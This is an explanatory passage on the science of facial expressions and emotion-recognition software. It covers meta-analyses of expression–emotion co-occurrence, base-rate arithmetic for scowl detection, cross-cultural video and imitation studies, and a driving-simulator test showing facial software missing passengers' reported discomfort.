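An emotion classifier would also have to label the other winners. Nineteen of the 174 lowered their brows, which is part of the facial configuration predicted for anger. Some champions cry, and The Psychologist describes research by Alex Krumer and Andrew Muse, who looked for tears of joy in videos of the winners of 446 Olympic gold medals. A classifier that has learned to associate tears with sadness could easily label a crying winner sad.

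Researchers have used software to compare how happy medallists are. Earlier work had suggested that silver medallists think about the gold they almost won, while bronze medallists are glad to have a medal at all. *Say Cheese* (2017), a University of Iowa thesis, tested this by running the program Facet on photographs of athletes on the medal stand. It found that near misses and prior expectations mattered, and that displays of emotion also varied with race and gender. Neuroscience News' *Facial Expression Software Knows Which Olympic Medal Makes You Happier and Why* covers research on pictures from the same archives. But a gold medallist's smile can come and go within a ceremony. If the photographs tended to show gold medallists during the anthem and bronze medallists waving to the crowd, the software would score the bronze medallists as happier, whatever they felt.

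## How often the predicted expression accompanies the emotion

The studies of athletes tested little besides smiling, and the share of judo winners who smiled depended heavily on which moment the researchers coded. Other experimenters have provoked other emotions, for instance by showing people a revolting film or angering them, and recorded whether their faces formed the predicted configuration. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Fernández-Dols had also worked on the studies of Olympic medallists and judo winners, so he came to the question as a critic of basic emotion theory.

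### Three averages

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) counts 69 experiments with almost 4,000 participants in the pooled studies. Durán and Fernández-Dols ran three analyses.

| What they averaged | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the full predicted configuration appeared, in studies that used FACS | .13 |
| How often the full configuration or part of it appeared, with FACS or another coding system | .23 |
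| Correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression | .30 |

The first two results are rates. Barrett takes the .13 to mean that 87% of participants did not show the full configuration. By Haidt and Keltner's thresholds, 13% is too low to count as even weak support for a predicted expression, and 23% is just high enough to count as weak support.

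The two rates differ partly because of how strict the coders were. An angry woman who lowers her brows and tightens her lips without moving her eyelids passes only the second test. That test is arguably fairer, since people seldom produce the full predicted expression, but it also counts more faces that have nothing to do with the emotion. Many people lower their brows while doing a crossword, for example, but few of them also raise their upper lids and tighten their lips.

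The third result is a correlation, so the .30 does not mean that the expression appeared 30% of the time.

Barrett adds that the full configurations did not appear more often than chance. This is harder to interpret than the 13%, because nobody knows in advance how often a face will scowl by chance. When viewers choose among six words, by comparison, chance is one in six. The natural baseline for scowling is how often people scowl when they are not angry.

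Durán and Fernández-Dols used a random-effects method, which assumes that the true rate differs between studies and estimates the average of those rates. They found that the samples did differ, and took this as a sign that facial expressions need a more complex explanation. An average of 23% could come from studies that all found about 23%, or from some that found 5% and others that found 60%. A developer therefore can't assume that bored or angry pupils in a classroom will show it 23% of the time, especially since power and the presence of other people both seem to affect expression.

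### From disgust to surprise

Both the rates and the correlations were highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Disgust may rank highest because experimenters usually produce it by presenting something foul, which people partly shut out by wrinkling the nose and narrowing the eyes.

Barrett cites the meta-analysis as showing that angry people scowled, at least partly, about 35% of the time. Three years earlier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, she had put the rate at about 25% and mentioned crying, smiling and gasping among the alternatives. Both figures count as weak support by Haidt and Keltner's thresholds.

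Surprise suits laboratory study because it is easy to cause harmlessly and has measurable effects on behaviour. In *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (2006), Rainer Reisenzein and three colleagues reported eight experiments that set up an expectation and then violated it. Self-reports and behaviour both indicated that most participants were surprised, but only 4% to 25% of participants, depending on the experiment, showed any sign of the predicted expression. Most of those only raised their eyebrows, and nobody showed the full expression of raised brows, widened eyes and open mouth.

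Participants did not show surprise more often when the researchers made the event more surprising, made it longer and more complex, or made the situation more social. Electrodes over the brow muscle, which can detect movements too small to see, picked up few movements that the cameras had missed. Yet most participants believed that they had looked very surprised. If people are this wrong about their own faces, their confidence that feelings show on the face is poor evidence that they do. Fridlund's graduate students, who expected smiling to track happiness closely in people who came alone, may have made a similar mistake.

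These surprises, produced in a laboratory, were small, but so are most of the reactions a camera would record in an office or a classroom. A defender of basic emotion theory could argue, perhaps correctly, that stronger surprises would show on the face.

### Large for psychology

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded in their meta-analysis that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted signals. Two years later, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023), a reply in the same journal, reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Tracy also ran the Burkina Faso study.

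At its largest, the association between emotion and expression was 50% larger than the average effect in social psychology. It also exceeded 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of research on personality and social behaviour. If the first comparison refers to the correlation of .30, the average effect in social psychology is about .20.

The comparison has some force, because what people do usually has many causes and any single one tends to explain only a little of it. A person's face also depends on who is watching, how expressive the person generally is, and whether they are talking, chewing or out of breath. Given these other influences, a correlation of .30 between feeling and expression is respectable, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that feelings have nothing to do with faces. But it doesn't show that basic emotion theory is right and its rivals are wrong. Barrett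 accepts that a scowl is one way of expressing anger in some situations, which would also produce a positive correlation.

Witkower and colleagues also objected that the meta-analysis excluded studies comparing the same person's reactions to several events from its main analyses, and studies of amusement from its main analyses of happiness. They argue that including both would make the associations even larger.

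Reisenzein's 2013 review included studies of amusement that compared each person only with themselves. In these studies, average correlations between amusement and facial expression reached .73. Comparing people this way removes the effect of some people moving their faces more than others whatever they feel.

Whether the average should include the excluded studies depends on its purpose. Amusement and happiness are different feelings, and people can be happy for hours without laughing, so a psychologist studying how happiness affects the face has reason to separate them. But emotion recognition software usually has a "happy" label and no "amused" one, so its makers could reasonably count a laugh at a joke as a success.

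A program that monitors the same driver for months could learn what that driver's face normally does, so the higher correlations from studies of one person over time would be relevant, at least for amusement. A program that analyzes a job applicant's face only once has no such baseline, so the correlation across different people, .30, is the better guide.

### A real link that diagnoses badly

Barrett saw the reply before it was published and answered it in a footnote. She writes that Witkower and colleagues treat above-chance results as if they showed strong reliability. She argues that weak to moderate averages leave plenty of room for error when someone infers a person's emotion from their face in the real world.

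Much of the disagreement is about the word "reliably". An effect can be called reliable because it replicates across studies. If an expression accompanied anger in 23% of cases in every study, it would be reliable in that sense but not by Barrett's criterion, because an observer who relied on it would miss 77% of angry people.

The correlation between how strongly people express an emotion and how strongly they say they feel it is .30. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 9%.

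If two people watch the same sad film and the correlation between expression and feeling is .30, the one with the sadder face also feels sadder with a probability of ½ + arcsin(.30)/π, or 60%, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. With a correlation of .73, the top of Reisenzein's range for amusement, the formula gives 76%.

People rate their feelings imprecisely and coders make mistakes, and both kinds of error weaken the measured correlation. If repeated ratings of the same feeling correlated at .7 and repeated codings of the same face at .8, the correlation without measurement error would be .30 / √(.7 × .8) = .40, and the shared variation would be 16%. The .7 and .8 are guesses, but a correction of this size seems fair to those who think emotions produce the predicted expressions, and it would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

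When expression and emotion are weakly correlated, researchers can still use expressions to compare the average emotion of large groups, but they can judge how any one person feels with very little accuracy. If one film makes viewers happier than another by half a standard deviation (roughly half the typical distance between a viewer and the average), a correlation of .30 implies a difference in expression of .15 standard deviations. A researcher could expect to detect that difference with about 700 viewers per film, provided that both audiences watched in the same kind of company.

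*What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) presents the dispute over expressions as an example of scientists talking past each other because they hold different philosophies. Researchers in one tradition see variation around a stable pattern as a complication, while those in the other see the variation as the finding. This may well explain why a correlation of .30 impresses one side and not the other. But a security officer deciding whether to stop a scowling passenger needs error rates, and those don't depend on which tradition is right.

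### From a scowl to anger

To calculate the probability that a scowling person is angry from the 35%, we also need the base rate of anger and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-angry people who scowl. Suppose that 2,000 people pass an airport camera and that 5% of them, or 100, are angry. At Barrett's rate, 35 of the 100 scowl. The table shows the result for two assumed false positive rates.

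| People who scowl without being angry | Angry people scowling | Others scowling | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 1,900 | 35 | 190 | 35/225 = 16% |
| 2% of 1,900 | 35 | 38 | 35/73 = 48% |

In both cases, a scowl raises the probability of anger, from 5% to 16% in one and to 48% in the other. But an officer who stopped everyone who scowled would still be wrong more often than not, and would miss 65 of the 100 angry people. With Barrett's older figure of 25% for how often angry people scowl, the probabilities would be 12% and 40%.

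At this base rate, a scowling person is more likely than not to be angry only if fewer than about 1.8% of people who aren't angry also scowl. To be 90% sure, the officer would need that figure to be about 0.2%, or one in 500.

Of the two assumed rates, 2% looks too low for any place where people read, think or face the sun, because the 35% includes partial scowls, and a lowered brow can be enough to count as one. Nineteen of the 174 judo winners on video, or 11%, lowered their brows within seconds of winning, and probably few of them were angry. This rate was measured rather than assumed, but the winners were exhausted, unlike most airline passengers, so it may not apply to passengers.

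Barrett writes that Durán and Fernández-Dols could not assess specificity because the original articles rarely reported it. To learn the false positive rate for scowling as a sign of anger, an experimenter must also count the scowls of people who are sad, afraid, bored or trying to remember something.

One study that did measure specificity, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau et al., 2021), used posed photographs of professional actors. Le Mau and colleagues found moderate reliability and specificity for some emotions, but judged these values considerably below what people would need to infer emotions confidently in everyday life. According to Barrett, one of the researchers, the highest specificity was .52, for scowling in anger, which she equates with a false positive rate of 48%. Using that rate in the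 airport calculation, a scowl would lower the probability of anger from 5% to just under 4%. That is hard to believe of ordinary passengers, since actors playing dramatic scenes probably scowl far more than people waiting for a flight. The figure is a reason to be cautious about false positives, not an estimate of how common they are at an airport.

The base rate of anger matters as much as the facial expression. If only 1% of passengers were angry, the results in the table would fall to 3% and 15%. In a quarrel where half the people present are angry, they would rise to 78% and 95%, but anyone there could already tell from the shouting that people were angry.

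These figures hold only if the software never mistakes one movement for another. Suppose it detects 90% of real scowls and reports a scowl on 2% of the faces that have none. The 16% then becomes 14%, and the 48% drops to 31%. The second figure falls further because calm people rarely scowl in that case, so the software's own mistakes make up about half of the false alarms.

### The faces that babies see

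Everyday recordings can show how common the predicted configurations are when no experimenter is trying to cause an emotion. Katie Hoemann, who also worked on the Hadza study, and her colleagues looked for them in hour-long recordings made every month in the homes of infants aged 6 to 17 months. *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* (KU News, November 2026) reports that the infants rarely saw full faces. When they did, exact matches to the predicted configurations were rare. The most common was the one for happiness, which appeared 12% of the time that a full face was in view.

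An infant who sees a full textbook smile for 12 per cent of face time, or about one minute in eight, has a fair number of chances to learn what it looks like. The other five configurations were rarer. The researchers counted only exact matches, so a partial scowl would not have counted as the configuration for anger.

Hoemann concludes that infants must learn about emotion largely from things other than the predicted facial expressions, and KU News mentions words, gestures, movement and touch. This is a problem for Ekman's idea of species-constant learning, because the experiences that people everywhere share would have to include seeing the expressions. It is less of a problem for the claim that the expressions are innate, since babies born able to recognise a scowl wouldn't need to have seen many.

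The recordings also don't show how often angry parents scowl. Finding out would require asking the parents what they were feeling at the time. Scowls could be rare even if every angry parent scowled, because parents may seldom be angry in front of a baby or may hold back while a recorder is running. Rarity could even make a scowl more informative. If calm adults almost never scowl around a baby, the false positive rate is low, and a scowl may well mean anger.

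## Six million videos and the case for shared expressions

Hoemann's home recordings showed that people rarely make the six textbook expressions in front of a baby. A far larger study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), examined more kinds of expression and the situations in which people make them. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner at the University of California, Berkeley, and their co-authors at Google used neural networks to analyse six million public videos from 144 countries. They found that people make similar expressions in similar situations across much of the world, which is the strongest large-scale evidence for shared expressions.

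### One network for faces, another for situations

The network that labelled faces was trained on ratings by English speakers in India. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, they made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long. In *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain that each clip had one face highlighted, and that raters marked any of 28 expressions they noticed, such as awe or confusion. The raters got no training, examples or definitions, because the researchers wanted to know how an ordinary person would see the face. The network processed each face frame by frame and retained information from earlier frames, since a face that looks angry for an instant may actually be showing awe. The researchers used the 16 expressions on which the network performed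 best.

The researchers used three million videos shot on mobile phones, which they thought were more likely to contain natural expressions. A separate network used each video's title, description and pictures to assign it contexts from a set of 653, such as weddings, weight lifting and fireworks.

That network could have labelled a video "practical joke" partly because the people in it were laughing, which would make the link between laughter and jokes circular. To check, the researchers labelled another three million videos with a network that used only the text and 1,953 contexts. The results were similar but slightly weaker. Cowen told Scientific American that he expected this because text is a less accurate guide to what is happening in a video. Some circularity in the first experiment would also explain the weaker results, but most of the pattern remained when the labels came from text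 alone.

### What was 70% the same

For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions was associated with each of 653 contexts, which gave 10,448 correlations per region. They then compared the regions by correlating these results, to see whether pairings that were strong in one region were also strong in others. In every region, faces labelled "amusement" were more common in videos of practical jokes, "awe" in videos of fireworks and "triumph" in videos of sport. Overall, the associations were 70% preserved across regions.

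Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. Africa's table was closest to the Middle East's and less like India's. But Cowen told Scientific American that each region also resembled the worldwide average, often more closely than it resembled any of its neighbours.

In a University of California press release, Yasmin Anwar wrote that people from different cultures share about 70% of the facial expressions they use in response to different situations. The 70% describes how similar the tables were. All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held up around the world, although her wording could suggest that only about 11 are universal and the other five are local.

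It also doesn't measure how strongly faces and situations go together. Imagine that "triumph" appears in 3% of sports videos and 1% of other videos in every region. The regions would match perfectly, although 97% of the sports videos contained no triumphant face. If one video in ten is about sport, a triumphant face would raise the chance that the video is about sport from 10% to 25%, so it would still be a poor guide to any one video.

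### What follows if the result is right

If the result is right, similar facial movements occur in similar public situations worldwide. That is hard to reconcile with Klineberg's and Birdwhistell's view that people learn most expressions from their culture, because arbitrary conventions would not lead people in Brazil and India to make the same faces at fireworks. The evidence also comes from faces people made in the course of their lives, which the photographs shown to the Fore could not provide. Keltner said in Anwar's press release that the study supports Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans".

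Barrett, who wrote a commentary accompanying the paper, called its use of video and context a step forward. But she objected that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl".

This objection matters less for the comparison between regions, because the network applied the same standard everywhere. Even if Brazilians would call the "triumph" face something else, the network would still find that kind of face in Brazilian sports videos. But it could only find kinds of expression that the Indian raters distinguished, so it would have missed an expression used only in Brazil. That makes the regions look more alike than they are. One label may also cover different facial configurations. If people in one region roar when they win and people in another grin, and the raters called both "triumph", the tables would show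 agreement even though the faces differed.

The behavioural ecology view could also explain the result. People at weddings, or on the receiving end of a practical joke, probably want much the same things from those around them wherever they live, so they would send similar signals. The study linked faces to situations without measuring what people felt or wanted, so it isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

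### What the videos leave out

The people in the six million videos did not report what they felt, so a wedding guest who smiled while unhappy about the marriage would still count as evidence that people smile at weddings. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh who peer-reviewed the paper, also warned that the expressions are not a readout of emotion or intention.

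The labels record perceived emotion, and the raters may not have judged the face alone. They watched the clip with the face highlighted, so a rater who noticed a stadium may have been more likely to call an open mouth triumphant. The network received only the face, but a helmet strap or ski goggles could still reveal the setting.

People also choose what to film and what to post. Someone who films a friend's reaction to a prank is hoping for a big laugh, and probably won't post the video if the friend only shrugs. People in these videos may also be performing for future viewers, an unseen audience much like the friend in Fridlund's experiment. Phone videos may be more natural than professional ones, but they are not a random sample of the expressions people make at weddings.

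Birdwhistell's objection about mass media also applies here. People who post videos of fireworks have usually seen other people's videos of fireworks, and could have learned from them how to look amazed. A study of YouTube can't rule this out, because remote communities like the Himba and the Trobrianders hardly post there.

Other researchers have since tried to link facial expressions to felt emotion on a large scale. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

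### Copying faces in six countries

Cowen and Keltner also worked on a follow-up, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It begins by criticising earlier machine learning work, including the video study, whose algorithm had learned from ratings in a single culture and captured less than half of the variation in expression there. It also points out that a person's age, sex or surroundings may influence how people judge a photograph of them.

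In China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela, 5,833 people took webcam pictures of themselves imitating facial expressions from a set of 4,659 photographs. For each photograph, they also chose from 48 terms for emotions and mental states, in English, Chinese, Amharic or Spanish, to say what the person in it was feeling, and rated each choice from 0 to 100. They produced 423,193 imitations, and another 7,957 people then rated imitations from their own country.

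A neural network was trained to predict, from an imitation alone, the average rating people in each country had given that expression. Men and women of different ages and backgrounds had copied each photograph, so the network could not rely on the appearance of the person in it. The network had a separate output for each term in each country, 288 in all, and no information about which terms were translations of each other. If it linked "anger" and its Chinese translation to the same facial movements, that was a finding rather than something the researchers had built in.

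The network found 28 patterns of facial movement that had a reliable meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them meant largely the same thing in all six.

| How the meaning compared across the six countries | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same word or its direct translation | 12 | anger, boredom, disgust, fear, joy, pain, sadness |
| Closely related words | 4 | contemplation in some countries, doubt in others |
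| Consistent, but not statistically significant in Ethiopia | 5 | calmness, confusion, interest |
| Subtle differences | 3 | awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia, craving in Venezuela |
| Larger differences | 4 | |

The average pattern across countries accounted for 63% of the variation in individual countries' patterns. The other 37% includes real cultural differences, imperfect translations and sampling error, which Brooks and colleagues could not separate, so true agreement could be higher than 63%.

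This is better evidence about perceived emotion than the word lists of 1969 in almost every way. People judged thousands of faces and could choose several terms from a list of 48 instead of six. The 21 shared meanings also include 13 of the 16 expressions from the video study.

The agreement is between national averages, though, and individuals may agree much less. Suppose that in each of two countries, 6 people out of 15 call a face angry, 5 call it determined and 4 call it disgusted. The two averages are identical, but two people, one from each country, would give the same answer only about a third of the time. A company that uses the software on a single face needs to know about that disagreement, which the averages don't show.

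The photographs weren't a random sample of faces either. The researchers found 1,786 of them by searching the web for emotion words and emotional situations, which favours pictures that somebody already considered expressive. Participants needed a webcam, and only 149 people in Ethiopia took part in the imitation task. Several of the researchers, including Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks, worked for Hume AI, which develops software for measuring expression.

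While imitating facial expressions, participants rated what they thought the face conveyed. Brooks and colleagues call these ratings "self-report", which could suggest that participants described their own emotions. The researchers write that they were not trying to find out which facial movements are definitive evidence of an emotional experience.

### Faces that nobody chose

Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, had developed a method that used a computer-generated face instead of photographs. In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012), she and four colleagues showed observers short animations of this face. For each one, a program randomly picked a few action units and gave each a random strength and timing. Most combinations resembled nothing in particular, but occasionally one looked to the observer like anger or fear.

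Each observer judged 4,800 animations, either naming one of the six usual emotions and rating its intensity or answering "don't know". The researchers could then work out which movements made that person more likely to answer "anger", and combine them into a model of the angry face the person had in mind. This method, called reverse correlation, is unrelated to reverse inference. It shows what people expect an emotion to look like, without a researcher deciding beforehand what the correct face is.

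Fifteen Western and 15 East Asian observers took part. The Westerners' models fell into six separate groups, one for each emotion, and were similar from person to person. The East Asians' models overlapped, especially those for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. East Asian observers also expected the eyes to show how intense an emotion was, through distinctive movements that the Westerners' models lacked.

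Thirty people are a small sample, although each gave thousands of answers. A more serious problem is that the list of six emotions came from Western research. East Asian observers may have had distinct expectations for emotions that were not on the list, and their models may have overlapped because the six words were a poor fit. The study is therefore better evidence against these six categories being universal than against shared expressions in general.

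Jack's group addressed this in a 2016 paper, *Four not six*. They first mapped the emotion words that people in each culture used, then modelled the expected faces for more than 60 emotions. They found four basic patterns common to both cultures, each conveying a combination of how pleasant, aroused and dominant the person seemed. Additional movements turned these into more specific expressions. Jack and her colleagues kept the idea of universality but now located it in a few broad signals, much as Russell's Minimal Universality would suggest.

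In 2018, Crivelli and Fernández-Dols joined the group to study the faces people expect in pain and in orgasm. Western and East Asian observers both expected the two faces to be clearly different. The expected face for pain was similar in the two cultures, while the one for orgasm differed. Yet studies of real people had found the two expressions almost impossible to tell apart. People can thus share an expectation about a facial expression that doesn't match the one people actually make, and this could also be true of the shared meanings that Brooks and colleagues found.

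The two lines of research conflict most directly over China. Brooks and colleagues found that anger, disgust and fear each had a distinct pattern there, with the same meaning as elsewhere, whereas Jack's East Asian observers had overlapping mental models of these emotions. Both results could be right. Someone may recognise a complete expression without being able to pick out its parts from random movements. Jack also compared individuals, while Brooks's network learned averages, in which individual differences largely cancel out.

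### Rival theories and the same data

The number of shared expressions seems to depend on the study. Ekman found six, Jack's group four, Cowen's video study 16 and Brooks's study 21. Brooks and colleagues argue that small samples make emotion look simpler than it is. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute disagreement about that structure to methods as well as theory.

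Northeastern Global News reports that scientists had hoped AI would settle which categories emotions fall into and whether each has a telltale expression. The 2026 review by Barrett and her co-authors found that the models tended to reproduce their designers' assumptions. A researcher who believes in emotion categories gives the network a list of them, averages the ratings within each one and treats the remaining variation as noise, so the network finds categories. A researcher who instead believes that every episode of anger is different looks for variation and will nearly always find some.

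Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, used brain data to demonstrate the problem. They reanalysed a study that had linked individual brain patterns to average ratings of 34 emotion categories. With a method that assumed as little as possible about the data's structure, they found large differences between individuals but not those links. Barrett, whose theory had predicted this outcome, was one of the researchers, so her own criticism applies here too. An analysis with fewer assumptions may also be more likely to miss a weak but real pattern.

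As a remedy, the 2026 review proposes testing competing theories against the same varied data. For expressions, this could mean recording people in many situations, along with who was present, what they reported feeling and what they were trying to do. Supporters of each theory would then try to predict the facial expressions of people whose recordings they had not used. Cowen's six million videos would not be enough for this test because they don't include reports of what people felt or intended.

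In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, published in Emotion Researcher, Cowen recalls noticing that scientists with different theories interpreted the same data in radically different ways. He blamed the datasets, which were too small and constrained to clearly support any theory, rather than the theories themselves. Barrett also wants richer data, but she thinks a larger dataset will not help if its labels and analysis assume one theory.

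A competition among 12 research groups suggests that sharing the data is not enough either. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* describes how the groups all received the same recordings of 30 people who had watched frightening, boring, relaxing and amusing videos, and used bodily measurements to predict what those people had felt from moment to moment. Some groups' models did better on people who were already in the training data, which could be evidence that emotional responses differ from person to person, but other groups' models, trained on the same recordings, did better on people who weren't in that data.

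## Testing the software against what people report feeling

To test whether software detects felt emotion, researchers need people's own reports as well as recordings of their faces. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that collected both from passengers in a simulated self-driving car. Carmakers want to know when passengers feel unsafe, and a camera bothers them less than a questionnaire or electrodes.

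### A harsh stop for a pedestrian

Thirty-two people sat in a simulator that moved with the car. The car drove down a straight road, took a wide right-hand bend and braked for a stop sign just after it. It drove either calmly or harshly, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed at the sign. Each passenger experienced all four combinations twice. The first pedestrian appeared without warning. Before the second round, the researchers falsely told passengers that the car might now hit the pedestrian.

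Throughout each ride, passengers turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (extremely comfortable). Comfort is not the same as feeling safe, since someone thrown sideways in a bend can be uncomfortable without feeling unsafe. But the car braked in exactly the same way with and without the pedestrian. In the calm rides, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort, while in the harsh rides, comfort fell about twice as far when the pedestrian was crossing. That extra discomfort must have come from what passengers saw in front of the car.

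The researchers analysed faces only in the harsh ride with the pedestrian, where they most expected a reaction. They used DDAMFN++, a freely available network that scores every video frame for the six usual emotions and neutral. They had also tried another network with excellent published results, but it classified every face as neutral, including the exaggerated expressions they made at their own webcam.

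Twenty-four passengers remained after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent knob ratings and those whose expressions the software could not read reliably. For 15 of them, the software returned "neutral" throughout both rides. Of the other nine, it labeled eight as happy at some point, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four as surprised. Fear was never the top label. Across all frames, neutral received 92% of the total confidence, happiness 3.1% and fear 0.19%.

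### An error of measurement or of inference

The 15 neutral results have two possible explanations. The passengers' faces may have moved without the software detecting it, which would be a measurement error. Or their faces may have hardly moved, in which case "neutral" correctly described their faces and the error would be to infer that these passengers felt comfortable. A better camera or network could fix only the first error.

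To check the software's labels, van Elburg and colleagues watched each passenger's video alongside the knob ratings. They concluded that the labels matched the visible expressions and that the software had not missed any apparent reaction. The network they rejected would have failed this check.

The researchers did this informal check themselves, without FACS coders, and knew how each passenger had rated the ride. The webcam was above the screen in a dim room, and some passengers wore large eye-tracking glasses, so both the software and the researchers could have missed small movements around the eyes. Still, it is unlikely that 15 people made clear expressions of fear that nobody could see on video, so most of the failure was probably in inferring feelings from faces rather than in detecting expressions.

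Perhaps nobody was afraid, as the software's output indicated. The passengers knew they were in a simulator, none of them pressed the emergency stop button, and many said they had enjoyed themselves. They could have been uneasy rather than frightened, and the smiles after the pedestrian crossed may have shown relief. But the software has no label for unease, and a car that relied on its output would have received no warning of the discomfort passengers reported.

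Passengers' faces also changed more between the two rides than their knob ratings, which were fairly consistent. Of the nine passengers who reacted, only one did so with the same intensity the second time, and four of the other eight showed no similar reaction.

Van Elburg and colleagues cite two earlier driving studies in which software never detected fear, one of them based on 31,180 images. Another study found signs of surprise and tension when a car came close to the vehicle ahead. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that measuring individual action units might detect reactions that emotion labels miss.

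Other signals worked better. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, differed between calm and harsh rides. A network that used it to predict the knob ratings came acceptably close 56% of the time on data held back from training. Using the car's movements instead raised this to 63%, and using both raised it to 65%. The comparison unfairly favored the car's movements because every ride in the same style followed the same recording.

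### What "accuracy" means

Van Elburg and colleagues chose DDAMFN++ partly for its high accuracy on standard tests. In these tests, accuracy is the share of pictures for which the software's label matches the one in the collection. Those labels come from observers, and nobody asked the people in the pictures what they had felt. For RAF-DB, 40 people labelled nearly 30,000 pictures from the internet. FER2013's 35,887 pictures came from web searches for emotion words, and people then checked them. AffectNet's roughly one million pictures also came from web searches, and annotators labelled several hundred thousand of them by hand.

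*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviews 167 studies and compiles recent scores. These are the highest scores it lists under each collection's standard rules.

| Collection | Material | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Web pictures | 92.6% |
| FER+ | The FER2013 pictures with new labels | 91.6% |
| FER2013 | Web pictures | 74.1% |
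| AffectNet, eight labels | Web pictures | 68.5% |
| AffectNet, seven labels | Web pictures | 68.4% |
| DFEW | Film clips | 77.5% |
| MAFW | Video clips | 58.5% |
| FERV39k | Video clips | 52.6% |

FER+ contains the same faces as FER2013, but an online crowd labeled them again, and the dataset records how their votes were split. The best score on the new labels is 17.5 percentage points higher than the best score on the old ones. Different programs achieved the two scores, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Because the faces are the same, none of the gap can come from a difference in what the people in the pictures felt.

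When two annotators labelled the same AffectNet pictures, they agreed on only 60.7% of them. Georgiou and colleagues think such disagreement may limit how high software can score. Software can still score above 60.7%, because by learning the typical answer it can match an annotator more often than a second annotator does. For example, if each annotator chose a picture's most popular label 77% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other seven at random, two annotators would agree on about 60% of pictures, but a program that always gave the most popular label would score 77%.

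Scores also fall when the software is tested on pictures from a different collection than the one it was trained on. One program scored 92.2% on RAF-DB after training on it, but 76.2% after training on AffectNet. Its score on AffectNet fell from 66.4% to 47.6% when it was trained on RAF-DB instead. The pictures a company takes of its customers with its own cameras are, in effect, another new collection.

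Even a perfect score would show only that the software labels faces as observers do. If the 15 passengers' faces were in RAF-DB, the 40 annotators would presumably have called them neutral, and the software would have been scored correct on all 15. Georgiou and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the outputs as predictions of visible behaviour "rather than direct measurements of internal emotional states".

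### Posed faces in the training data

Developers use web pictures partly because they expect the expressions to be more natural than laboratory poses. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked a random sample of about 380 pictures from each of two collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

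There is no established way to tell from a picture whether someone is posing, so Khan and Stinson made their own rules. They counted a smile as posed if the muscle around the eye was inactive. For other expressions, they looked for a recognisable actor in a film scene, a single-colour background, or a person looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light. The rule for smiles is doubtful, since people can fake a smile that uses the eye muscle (a Duchenne smile) and can smile politely without posing. Khan and Stinson also sampled every emotion label equally, although happy faces are far more common in both collections, so the percentages do not apply to the collections as a whole. The percentages are rough, but they show that many of these supposedly natural pictures are posed.

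Software has generally done better on posed expressions than on spontaneous ones. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, report that commercial programs typically recognised 70% to 90% of posed textbook expressions. When people reacted spontaneously to emotional pictures, two such programs could barely distinguish pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones. Those programs are now old, but newer ones still learn from collections that contain many posed expressions.

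Software trained on posed faces can also learn the wrong expression for an emotion. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque and colleagues (2012) asked people to act out frustration, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. The researchers then actually frustrated people with an online form that discarded their answers. People smiled in 90% of these cases, even though they reported being frustrated. Software trained on the acted faces would learn that frustrated people rarely smile.

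Hoque and colleagues also trained a program on the real smiles, using how each smile developed over time. It distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy, while human observers did worse than chance on the frustrated ones. This is good evidence that a face can contain information about feeling that observers miss, and that software can use it if the labels come from the situation and people's own reports. But the program only had to choose between two known situations, whereas a smile at work could also be polite, embarrassed or proud.

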